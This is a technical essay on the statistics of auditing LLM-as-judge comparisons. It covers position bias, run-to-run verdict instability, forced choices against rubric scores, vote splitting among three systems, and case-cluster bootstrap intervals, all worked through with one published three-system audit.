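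In their tests with four open-weight judges, the averaged probabilities were better than a simple count of agreements at identifying wrong verdicts. An average of 50% can still come from a judge that gives each answer 50% in both orders or from one that gives 100% to whichever answer comes first. To distinguish the two cases, an auditor has to keep the probabilities from both orders. The method also requires access to the judge's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

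Some evaluation software now runs each comparison in both orders. The tool documented in Microsoft's *Grader*, for example, reverses the order on a second run.

Three outputs can be shown in six possible orders. With 90 cases, an auditor can use each order for 15 cases, which puts every system first in exactly 30. This requires no extra calls and leaves less to chance than shuffling each case independently. The auditor can also find out which individual verdicts depend on order by rotating the outputs so that each one appears once in each place, which takes three calls per case for each judge.

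Tang and colleagues don't report how they ordered the three outputs in the main text or in the appendix on the audit. They mention neutral labels, but a label such as "Output 1" could have belonged to the same system in every case. This matters because order alone could account for the margin. Suppose CBEA+LCV always came first, and the judge picked it in 35 of its 90 wins only because it came first. Without those 35 wins, it would have 55, the same as raw prompt stuffing.

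Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened. The team also describes a package of review materials that contains the blinded items, the label key and the winner selections. If the items preserve the original order, anyone with the package can count how many wins went to each position, and the count could be published in one line.

### Asking the same question again

A judge can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same, because a language model normally chooses each word partly at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how often this happens, using 29 tasks in ten categories, including coding, writing and ethics. Each task had two good answers, one by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, the default setting. They also scored each answer separately 50 times on a ten-point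 scale.

Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict on a task. It averaged 13.6% across the two judges, but the instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge had eight tasks above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, which means the most common verdict on that task came up in 44% of the runs. A rate above 50% is possible because the judges could also call a tie, which gave them three possible verdicts.

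The flip rate understates how often two runs would produce different winners. If a judge picks one answer in 80% of runs and the other in 20%, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs will produce different winners 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

To find how many runs give a stable verdict, Yagubyan drew smaller samples from the 50 runs and compared each sample's majority verdict with the majority of all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90% and 11 runs 95%. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 runs. An auditor can therefore run each case a few times and use the remaining runs on cases where the verdicts differ.

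Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to technical variation on the provider's servers, such as rounding differences. Answer order could also have caused some of them. The main experiment shuffled the answers between runs. If the temperature-0 runs did too, a judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50%, and one task had a rate of exactly 50%.

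The study's best-known figure on position bias is difficult to interpret for a similar reason. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and it had also written every answer A. Answer A won the majority of runs on 21 of the 29 tasks (72%, p = 0.024), which Yagubyan reads as a preference for the first position.

If the order was random and the verdicts refer to the answers, position does not explain the 72%. It could reflect self-preference, which Yagubyan acknowledges as a partial explanation, or better answers. If the verdicts refer to positions instead, a judge that firmly preferred one answer would have had a flip rate near 50%, yet this judge never changed its verdict on eight tasks. The 17 majorities out of 29 for GPT-4.1-mini (59%) could easily have arisen by chance. Norman and colleagues provide much better evidence of position bias, because their judges saw each pair in both orders.

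Yagubyan's judges are also small models from 2024 and 2025. Norman and colleagues repeated their comparisons at temperature 0 with 16 judges, including several from 2026, and found an average repeatability of 0.943 on MT-Bench, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 but also had the largest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-largest bias and a repeatability of 0.988.

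A judge that always chose the first answer would show this combination, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, because it would give the same verdict in every repeat and reverse it whenever the answers were swapped. Repeating a prompt removes only the random part of the judge's error, so if the order stays fixed, a majority of 11 runs will reproduce the bias more reliably than a single run. Norman and colleagues therefore advise anyone who measures a repeatability above 0.95 to check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

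Tang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and report one selection per judge and case. If their judges were as inconsistent as GPT-4.1-mini at that setting, about 14 of the 180 selections would differ from the judge's usual verdict. These random errors would largely cancel out and tend to shrink the margin. A consistent preference for one position in the prompt would not cancel out unless the systems rotated through that position. With a fixed budget, the auditors would have gained more from varying the order than from repeating the calls.

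Varying the judge's instructions is also worthwhile, because an audit that uses only one wording can't show how much its result depends on that wording. Yagubyan rewrote the judge's prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten tasks. The preferred answer changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and task. Some of those would have changed on a rerun of the same prompt, because the verdicts on several tasks were close.

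### When the scores and the winners disagree

In Tang and colleagues' audit, each judge scored every system from 0 to 2 on six dimensions over 90 cases, for a maximum of 1,080 points. Raw prompt stuffing outscored CBEA+LCV by 902 points to 890 with DeepSeek (an average of 1.670 against 1.648) and by 910 to 893 with Qwen (1.685 against 1.654). Yet both judges selected CBEA+LCV's output as the most faithful more often than raw prompt stuffing's.

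This can happen without any inconsistency, because the size of each difference affects an average but not a count of wins. In an invented example with ten cases, the outputs in each case are scored out of 12 points, and the judge always selects the one with the higher total.

| Cases | Points for X | Points for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 10 | X |
| 4 | 8 | 11 | Y |
| Average or total | 9.8 | 10.4 | X, by 6 to 4 |

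X wins more cases, but Y has the higher average because X's losses are large. CBEA+LCV might follow this pattern. It makes fewer recommendations, so it could win narrowly where caution was right and lose heavily where the user needed an answer. The published averages can't confirm this because they don't show how scores varied across cases.

The judge may also give the dimensions different weights when it chooses a winner. Suppose one output breaks the user's rent limit and scores 0 for constraint fidelity, but gets full marks on the other five dimensions, for a total of 10. Another meets every condition but is a little thin, and scores 9 in total. A judge that has to name the most faithful output can reasonably choose the second. The first still has the higher plain average, because two points lost for a broken condition count the same as two points lost for clumsy prose.

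The published scores only partly support this explanation. Across both judges, raw prompt stuffing led by 29 points overall. It was ahead by 15 points on evidence coverage, 11 on surface coherence, 4 on consequence continuity, and a combined 4 on constraint fidelity and appropriate personalization. CBEA+LCV was ahead by 5 points on handling cases with no feasible option.

A judge looking for fidelity has good reason to discount the 11 points for surface coherence, but less reason to discount evidence coverage, because the reference presumably asks for it. The totals also don't show that the judges often marked raw prompt stuffing down for breaking conditions. If some dimension did tip the selections towards CBEA+LCV, it was most likely the handling of cases with no feasible option. The auditors could check this by reporting the winners separately for each type of case.

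They could also count how often the selected output had the highest total score alone, tied for the highest, or had a lower total. Many ties would mean that the selections depended on differences too small to show up in the rubric scores. If the selected output often had a lower total, the judge must have been using some standard other than the sum of the six dimension scores.

### Whether a forced choice adds information or noise

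The selections are more useful than the scores only if they reflect real differences between the answers, and Yagubyan's results cast some doubt on that. The scores for the two answers to a task differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither set of answers scored significantly higher overall. Yet both judges named winners when asked to compare the answers. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can turn a weak or non-existent preference into a definite verdict.

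A small difference in scores can also mean that the scale doesn't distinguish well between answers. Yagubyan's answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher. Choosing between these explanations requires an independent label for which answer is better, which Yagubyan didn't have.

Landesberg did have such labels for the 7,000 pairs on which GPT-5's separate scores often tied. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that a judge achieves, so choosing at random counts as 0% and always choosing the better answer counts as 100%. Choosing by separate scores recovered 21.1%, and asking for a direct comparison recovered 61.2%. On the tied pairs, the direct verdicts were right 94.1% of the time when the labels were far apart and 66.3% when they were close, which is still better than guessing.

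The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Landesberg also found that direct comparison did worse in a smaller test, where the judge had to find the best of four answers by either scoring each one or comparing all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with scores and 12.3% with comparisons. For GPT-5, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%, on only 40 prompts. Direct comparison evidently helps when the judge is accurate enough and the scores tie too often, and an auditor can't assume that both conditions hold.

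*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026), a reanalysis of a related public dataset, shows that a forced choice may hide ties. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, and the labels came from GPT-5. The judge gave 61% of the answers the same score, 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores tied on 12 of 14 pairs in which both answers came from the same model with the same instructions, but on only 2 of 20 pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. Most of these ties were appropriate because the paired systems were equivalent. Requiring the judge to name a winner would have turned the 14 ties into wins and losses that meant very little.

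Sood argues that judges are better at ordering answers than at measuring them, and reports that the judge's order was right in 22 of the 26 pairs without a tie. But 18 of those pairs were easy because they included an unhelpful answer, and the judge got all of them right. It got only four of the other eight right. This sample is too small to show that the judge can order systems of similar quality.

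An auditor can reduce ties without forcing a choice by averaging several scores for each answer. Landesberg tried this on 500 prompts with four answers each. With one score per answer, the top place was tied on 99% of prompts. Averaging five scores reduced this to 29% and raised the rate at which the judge found the best answer from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers when they were close achieved nearly the same accuracy, 51.0%, with fewer than eight calls per prompt instead of twenty.

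Judges rarely declare ties in direct comparisons, so the low number of ties in Tang and colleagues' audit is weak evidence that the outputs clearly differed. Some selections probably reflect a small but real advantage in fidelity, while others probably reflect a judge's bias that affects the choice only when two outputs are about equally faithful.

### Choosing among three, or two at a time

When a judge picks the best of three outputs, similar systems can split the vote. Suppose an audit of 90 cases compares system P with Q and a slightly modified version of Q. P is best in 40 cases, Q in 27 and the modified version in 23, so P has the largest winner share. But if Q also beats P in the 23 cases won by the modified version, Q would beat P by 50 cases to 40 when only those two are compared.

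In Tang and colleagues' audit, the validator-only system may have split CBEA+LCV's vote in this way, because the two share a validation step that raw prompt stuffing lacks. If so, the 19.4-point margin understates CBEA+LCV's lead.

Separate pairwise contests would settle the matter, but they would take more calls. Comparing CBEA+LCV with raw prompt stuffing in both orders would take 360 calls with two judges and 90 cases. Comparing all three pairs would take 1,080, against 180 for a single choice among three. A design common on public leaderboards compares every system with one fixed opponent, called an anchor, and needs fewer calls than comparing all pairs.

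Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 anchors and found that very strong and very weak ones worked worst. Their strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, so comparing the others with o3 on those prompts did not help rank them. They advise against using an anchor with three or fewer systems. The validator-only system would be a poor anchor anyway, because CBEA+LCV and raw prompt stuffing would probably both beat it in most cases.

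Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many decided comparisons it takes to detect one system's lead over another. If the better system truly wins 65% of them, 67 are enough for an 80% chance of detecting its lead with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If it wins 60%, it takes 153. Ties don't count, so if 39% of comparisons tie, the total needed rises from 153 to 251. With 90 cases and one judge, a pairwise contest could therefore reliably detect a 65% win rate if no more than 23 cases tied, but not a 60% win rate.

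Pairwise contests can also fail to produce an overall winner. Suppose 90 cases fall into three equal groups.

| Cases | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | X | Y | Z |
| 30 | Y | Z | X |
| 30 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by 60 cases to 30, Y beats Z by 60 to 30, and Z beats X by 60 to 30. The judge's ranking is consistent within every case, and the cycle appears only in the totals. Asking the judge to pick one winner from all three would give each system a winner share of one third and hide the cycle. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking, would also hide it. The model gives each system one strength and derives the chance of each win from the difference in strength, so it would rate all three equal here. An auditor who finds a cycle should report the three contests separately and look at what distinguishes the groups of cases that were ranked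 differently.

A cycle within a single case is a different problem, in which the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X on the same three outputs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges' preferences broke the rule against such cycles. A judge that chose at random in all three contests would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, or in about 22 of 90 cases. Pairwise judging therefore also provides a check on the judge. If the number of cycles is close to 22, the judge is mostly guessing, whatever the winner shares are.

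## How the case-cluster bootstrap computes its intervals

Tang and colleagues collected 180 winner selections from only 90 cases. Both judges read the same three outputs for each case, so their selections are not independent. If one output recommends a flat above the user's rent limit, DeepSeek and Qwen will probably both pass over it. Qwen's selection still adds some information to DeepSeek's, but less than a selection from a new case would.

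The width of a confidence interval depends on how much independent information the sample contains. Suppose the two judges were copies of one model and always agreed. The second 90 selections would repeat the first 90, and a formula that counted all 180 as independent would give an interval that was too narrow. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) makes the same point about reading tests, where several questions about one passage yield less information than the same number of questions about different passages.

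A case-cluster bootstrap treats the case as the unit of sampling. A cluster is a group of observations with a shared source, here the two selections for one case. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples by drawing new samples from the existing one. The auditors can't collect ninety new cases thousands of times, so they use their original ninety to represent all the cases they might have used.

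### The steps

1. List the 90 cases, with both judges' selections beside each one.
2. Draw a case at random, write down both of its selections, and return the case to the list. Do this 90 times, which gives one resample of 180 selections.
3. Compute each system's winner share in the resample, the share of ties, and the margin.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and store the results.
5. Sort the stored values of each statistic and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of its 95% interval. With 10,000 resamples, these are roughly the 250th and the 9,750th values.

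Each case goes back on the list after it is drawn, so some cases appear several times in a resample and others not at all. On average, a resample contains about 57 different cases out of the 90. This variation in the cases imitates the differences between one audit and another. The judges stay the same in every resample, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of judges.

It is essential that step 2 keeps the two selections for a case together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) states the rule as "We resample the cluster and never the row". Drawing correlated rows one at a time understates the variance, just as a formula that assumes independent data does. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proves that intervals from whole-item resampling become valid as the number of items grows, if the items are independent. With very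 few cases, the intervals can be too narrow. In a *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) simulation, 95% intervals from 15 cases contained the true value 92% of the time.

Tang and colleagues don't state how many resamples they drew. Landesberg used 5,000, and *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), which has 400 cases with five decisions each, used 10,000. For CBEA+LCV's winner share, random variation in the resampling would move each end of the interval by about 0.4 percentage points with 1,000 resamples and about 0.1 with 10,000. The share can only change in steps of 1/180, or 0.56 points, so there is little reason to go beyond 10,000. Extra resamples reduce only this noise, not the uncertainty that comes from having too few cases.

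### One resample by hand

Suppose two judges compare systems A and B on four cases.

| Case | Selections | A's share of the case | A's share minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | A, B | ½ | 0 |
| 3 | B, B | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | A, A | 1 | +1 |

A has five of the eight selections, or 62.5%, and B has 37.5%. The margin is 25 points in A's favour.

Drawing four cases with replacement might give 3, 1, 3 and 2, so the resample consists of BB, AA, BB and AB. A has three of the eight selections (37.5%), B has five (62.5%), and the margin is −25 points. The lead reverses because case 3 is counted twice and case 4 is left out. A draw of 1, 4, 2 and 1 would instead give A seven of the eight selections and a margin of 75 points.

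Drawing four times from four cases can produce 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely sequences. Counting the sequences that lead to each margin gives the whole bootstrap distribution without simulation.

| Margin (points) | −100 | −75 | −50 | −25 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 1 | 4 | 14 | 28 | 49 | 56 | 56 | 32 | 16 |

The lowest 2.5% of 256 sequences is 6.4 sequences. Five sequences have a margin below −50, and the next fourteen have a margin of exactly −50, so the 2.5th percentile is −50. The highest margin, 100, occurs in 16 sequences (6.25%), so the 97.5th percentile is 100. The interval runs from −50 to 100 points, so these four cases can't show which system is better. With ninety cases there are far too many sequences to list, so a computer samples a few thousand.

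### The margin as an average over cases

The last column of the four-case table contains a difference for each case, and the margin is the average of that column. In Tang and colleagues' audit, the difference for case *i* is

d_i = (x_i − y_i) / 2

where x_i is the number of judges who selected CBEA+LCV's output and y_i is the number who selected raw prompt stuffing's. It is +1 if both judges selected CBEA+LCV, and 0 if they split between the two systems or if neither judge selected either one. It is +½ if one judge selected CBEA+LCV and the other declared a tie or selected the validator-only output. The average of d_i over the 90 cases is (90 − 55) / 180, the published margin of 19.4 points. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, defines the gap between two models in the same way, as the mean of their differences on each question.

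Each resample therefore gives both systems' shares and the margin between them, all from the same drawn cases, so the comparison stays paired. If a resample contains many cases that CBEA+LCV won, it will usually contain fewer that raw prompt stuffing won, and the margin reflects both.

On ordinary benchmarks, pairing usually narrows the interval for the difference between two models' scores. Leading models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, and Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between their question scores. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question largely cancels out the effect of the question's difficulty.

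Winner selections have the opposite pattern, because a selection that goes to one system can't go to another. Tang and colleagues' published intervals imply a correlation of about −0.6 between CBEA+LCV's and raw prompt stuffing's shares of each case. Ignoring the pairing in this kind of audit therefore makes the lead look more certain than it is. Bootstrapping the two systems separately and combining the results as if they were unrelated would put the margin between about 8.0 and 30.8 points, while paired resampling gives an interval of 5.0 to 33.9.

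### The published intervals

The table below compares Tang and colleagues' published intervals with those from a standard formula that treats all 180 selections as independent. The last two columns are new calculations from the paper's counts and intervals.

| Statistic | Observed | Published 95% interval | If all 180 were independent | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBEA+LCV share | 50.0% | 41.7 to 58.3 | 42.7 to 57.3 | 1.30 |
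| Raw prompt stuffing share | 30.6% | 22.8 to 38.3 | 23.8 to 37.3 | 1.34 |
| Validator-only share | 17.8% | 11.1 to 25.0 | 12.2 to 23.4 | 1.55 |
| Tie share | 1.7% | 0 to 3.9 | −0.2 to 3.5 | 1.08 |
| CBEA+LCV margin over raw prompt stuffing | 19.4 points | 5.0 to 33.9 | 6.6 to 32.2 | 1.27 |

The interval for the margin lies entirely above zero, so the choice of cases would not easily explain CBEA+LCV's lead. The size of the lead is much less certain. A lead of 5 points would be 9 selections out of 180, and a lead of 33.9 points would be 61. The interval for raw prompt stuffing's share includes one third, the share it would get from a judge choosing at random.

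The paper doesn't name the type of interval, but it is very probably a percentile interval, with endpoints read from the sorted shares of the resamples. Every published endpoint is a multiple of 1/180. For CBEA+LCV's share, the endpoints correspond to 75 and 105 selections out of 180. Each resample contains exactly 180 selections, so its shares are always multiples of 1/180, and so are percentile endpoints taken from them. An interval computed as the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors would almost never have both endpoints at multiples of 1/180.

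The audit could also have used the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) method, as *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* does for its single-quantity metrics. BCa also takes its endpoints from the resamples, but it adjusts the percentiles to allow for bias and skew. The two methods should give nearly the same intervals for CBEA+LCV's share and the margin, whose published intervals are symmetric around the observed values.

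With three ties, the formula for independent selections puts the lower end of the tie share's interval at −0.2%, which is impossible. Reading the endpoints off the resamples avoids this, because a resample can't contain a negative number of ties.

The bootstrap interval for ties can be calculated by hand. If the three ties came from three different cases, a resample misses all of them with probability (87/90)^90, or 4.7%, which is more than 2.5%, so the lower end is zero. The same reasoning puts the upper end at seven ties, or 3.9%, as published. If both judges had declared a tie on the same case, the upper end of a percentile interval would have been eight ties, so the published interval suggests that this never happened.

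### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. Suppose each case has *m* selections, each with variance σ², and any two selections for the same case have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the case's average:

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

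With independent selections, the variance would be σ²/m. The expression in square brackets is therefore the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With two judges, *m* is 2 and the design effect is 1 + ρ. It equals 1 if the judges' selections are unrelated and 2 if they always agree, in which case the second judge adds no information.

Tang and colleagues don't report a design effect, but their intervals are enough to estimate one. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the design effect is the squared ratio of the clustered width to the independent width. For CBEA+LCV's share, the published interval extends 8.33 points on either side of 50%, compared with 7.30 points for independent selections. The ratio is 1.14, which gives a design effect of 1.30 and a correlation within a case of about 0.3. This estimate is rough because the endpoints move in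 steps of 1/180, so a design effect anywhere between about 1.2 and 1.4 could have produced the same interval.

At a design effect of 1.3, the 180 selections contain about as much information on CBEA+LCV's share as 138 independent ones. If each judge selected CBEA+LCV half of the time, a correlation of 0.3 means that both probably selected it in about 29 cases, neither did in about 29, and only one did in about 32. If the judges had chosen independently, both would have selected it in 22 or 23 cases.

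The judges named the same winner in 60% of cases, which provides a check on these estimates. Given the overall shares, two unrelated selections would match 37.5% of the time, so the judges' chance-corrected agreement is (0.60 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or 0.36. In theory, this should equal the average of the within-case correlations for the four possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's variance. The design effects in the table also give a weighted average of 0.36. The agreement figure and the intervals come from separate calculations, so the match is good evidence that the bootstrap kept each case's selections together.

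In this audit, allowing for clustering makes only a modest difference, lowering the bottom of the margin's interval from 6.6 to 5.0 points, still above zero. Ignoring clustering would have caused a much larger error if the team had repeated its calls. If each judge had answered every prompt ten times and given the same answer each time, the audit would have had 1,800 selections, and the formula for independent data would have put CBEA+LCV's share at 50% plus or minus 2.3 points. A case-cluster bootstrap would still have given plus or minus 8.3 points, because ten copies of each selection leave the case's average unchanged.

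### Measured effects in other studies

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, measured the effect of clustering by running the bootstrap with and without it. They asked four models to each propose an experiment for every one of 200 sets of related papers, called contexts. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the six pairs of proposals for each context in both orders, which produced 2,400 judgements on 1,200 pairs.

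The team combined the two orders into one outcome per pair, since counting them separately would have doubled the apparent sample. The pairs were still partly dependent because each proposal appears in three of the six pairs for its context, so one bad proposal can lose all three. The team therefore compared the intervals from resampling the 1,200 pairs with those from resampling the 200 contexts.

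| Model | Interval width, resampling pairs | Interval width, resampling contexts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.268 | 0.299 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.248 | 0.302 | 22% |
| GLM-5 | 0.245 | 0.311 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.277 | 0.333 | 20% |

The widths are for the models' Bradley–Terry strengths. Squaring the ratios gives design effects between about 1.2 and 1.6, similar to those in Tang and colleagues' audit. Both methods gave the same ranking of the four models in all 10,000 resamples, because the models' strengths were far enough apart that the wider intervals did not affect their order.

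Clustering can change a conclusion when the clusters are large, even if the correlation within them is tiny. Kotawala examined the top ten models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models were 6.6 points apart. The correlation of their score differences within a subject was 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, the design effect was 31.5. If the questions were independent, 432 would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. Allowing for clustering raised the number needed to 13,621, more than the test contains.

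Of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking, the number that the test was too small to resolve rose from four to six. When Kotawala sorted the questions into random groups instead of subjects, the number returned to four, so the grouping procedure alone didn't cause the increase. Fourteen subjects are few for estimating a correlation, but at least five pairs remained unresolved in 99.9% of resamples of the subjects.

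Whether to treat subjects as clusters depends on the claim the leaderboard is meant to support. If the claim is about which model is better at academic questions in general, the interval should allow for a different choice of subjects, because another test might cover subjects that suit the other model. This is unnecessary if the claim is only about these 14 subjects. An auditor faces the same decision when several cases involve the same user or come from one template. If new cases would involve new users or templates, the auditor should resample users or templates, keeping all the cases from each one together.

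If the right grouping is unclear, the auditor can try more than one. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how often misleading passages lead models to a wrong answer. They sorted 959 questions into 489 clusters, then repeated the analysis with 132 larger groups that also linked questions with shared documents or sources of wrong options. They used the same draws for every model and test condition, which kept the comparisons paired. Most of the main findings were large differences, but one small effect depended on the grouping. A true passage about a different entity, place or time from the one in the question misled models 0.89 points more often when it came before the correct passage than when it came after. The interval for this difference was 0.33 to 1.55 with the 489 clusters, but it included zero with the larger groups.

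### Clustered standard errors

A formula can often replace the resampling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for tests whose questions come in related groups. For a winner share, the formula can be written as

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ]

where *n* is the total number of selections and s̄ is the system's overall share. The score s_ic is 1 if selection *i* in case *c* went to the system and 0 if it didn't. The inner sum adds the deviations within a case before squaring them. If both judges select the system, or neither does, the deviations add up. If the judges split, the deviations partly cancel.

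In the four-case example, A's share is 0.625. A selection of A deviates from that share by +0.375 and a selection of B by −0.625. Summing the deviations within each case gives 0.75, −0.25, −1.25 and 0.75. The squares of these totals add up to 2.75, whose square root is 1.66. Dividing by the eight selections gives a standard error of 0.207, or 20.7 points, which exactly equals the standard deviation of A's share across the 256 possible sequences. A formula for eight independent selections would give 17.1 points.

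For the margin, each selection scores +1 if it went to the first system, −1 if it went to the second, and 0 otherwise. Miller gives the equivalent formula for the difference between two models' question scores. A 95% interval is the observed value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Miller also shows how large the correction can be on standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error divided by ordinary standard error |
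|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

MGSM contains ten versions of each problem, and accounting for this clustering multiplies the standard error by 1.88. That ratio corresponds to a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28 within a problem, close to the 0.3 in Tang and colleagues' audit. The audit's standard error grows by only about 14%, mostly because each case has two selections rather than ten.

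Miller regards bootstrapping as unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. For the main winner shares and the margin in Tang and colleagues' audit, the formula should give nearly the same intervals. The bootstrap is more useful for rare outcomes, such as the three ties, and for results without a simple formula, such as a ranking. It also keeps intervals within the range of possible values. In the four-case example, the upper end of the margin's interval is 106 points with the formula and 100, the maximum possible, with the bootstrap.

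### Software and records

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library with a function, cluster_ci, that computes intervals by resampling whole clusters. To use such a function, an auditor needs a table with one row per selection and a column that identifies the case. Tang and colleagues also list their bootstrap scripts among the materials they provide for reproducing the audit.

An auditor can use an ordinary bootstrap function by first averaging each case's two selections, which leaves 90 rows to resample. This gives the same result as long as every case has the same number of selections. If one judge failed to return a verdict on some cases, averaging would give a lone selection the same weight as two selections from another case. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) points out that clustering changes what the bootstrap redraws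 but not how the estimate is weighted, so the auditor still has to decide whether selections or cases should count equally. To give every selection equal weight, the auditor divides the system's total in each resample by the number of selections in that resample.

All of these methods require the individual selections and the case each one belongs to. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports some rates for which its authors had kept only the totals. Each rate came from 670 judged outputs to just 52 prompts. Without the separate judgements, the authors could not run a cluster bootstrap, so they calculated the intervals as if they had 52 observations. This was cautious because it treats all the outputs for a prompt as if they contained no more information than one. Tang and colleagues' materials include the winner selections for all 90 cases, so anyone with access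 to them can rerun the bootstrap.

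## How far the interval can be trusted with ninety cases

The coverage of an interval method is the share of its intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95% for 95% intervals. Auditors can't measure coverage from a single audit because they don't know the true value, so researchers estimate it by simulation. They choose a true value, generate many datasets from it, compute an interval from each and count how many intervals contain the chosen value.

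Percentile bootstrap intervals tend to contain the true value less often than they should when there are few clusters. Cases vary slightly less around their own average than around the true one, so resampling them understates the variance. The method also treats the estimated variance as exact. A standard t interval corrects for both problems. For a simple average, the bootstrap interval is about 37% narrower than the t interval with 5 clusters, 9% narrower with 20 and 2% narrower with 90. The same correction would widen the interval for Tang and colleagues' margin from 5.0–33.9 points to about 4.7–34.2.

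### Coverage in simulations

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied programs that sort texts into categories when each person in the sample has written several texts. In the simulated population of 2,000 people, accuracy averaged 90% and results for the same person had a correlation of about 0.1. Anglin drew 1,000 samples at each size, from 5 to 50 people, with about 3 or about 30 texts per person.

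With about 30 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage, and it stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people. With about 3 texts per person, it still fell somewhat short, but a version with a small correction for extreme rates stayed close to 95%. A standard formula that ignored the clusters and treated all the texts as independent covered the true accuracy only about 65% of the time when there were about 30 texts per person.

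Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100% and generated 200 datasets for each. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did so less than 95% of the time.

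They then grouped the questions into clusters and tried several methods, including the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends. Only a Bayesian clustered model had the right coverage at every size. In this model, each cluster has its own success rate, and these rates scatter around an overall rate. Fitting it estimates both the overall rate and the scatter.

The test favoured the Bayesian model because the simulated data came from the same model and prior distributions that the analysis assumed, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. In further tests where the true accuracies did not follow the assumed prior, Bayesian coverage was still generally no worse than that of the usual intervals.

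The strongest warning comes from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which tested bootstrap intervals on simulated samples of up to 100 items. The simulations covered pass/fail outcomes, continuous scores and five-point ratings, and included deliberately difficult cases, such as comparisons in which one system won almost every disagreement. The intervals were too narrow nearly everywhere. For the difference between two systems' pass rates on the same items, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. Arawjo advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

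| Setting | Sample | Correlation within a cluster | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues' audit | 90 cases, 2 selections each | about 0.3 | unknown; observed shares 2% to 50% |
| Anglin, few texts | 5 to 50 people, about 3 texts each | about 0.1 | 90% |
| Anglin, many texts | 5 to 50 people, about 30 texts each | about 0.1 | 90% |
| Bowyer and colleagues, clustered | 3 to 100 questions in total | about 0.6 on average | 0% to 100% |
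| Arawjo, pass/fail | up to 100 items, 1 result per system | none | 2% to 98% |

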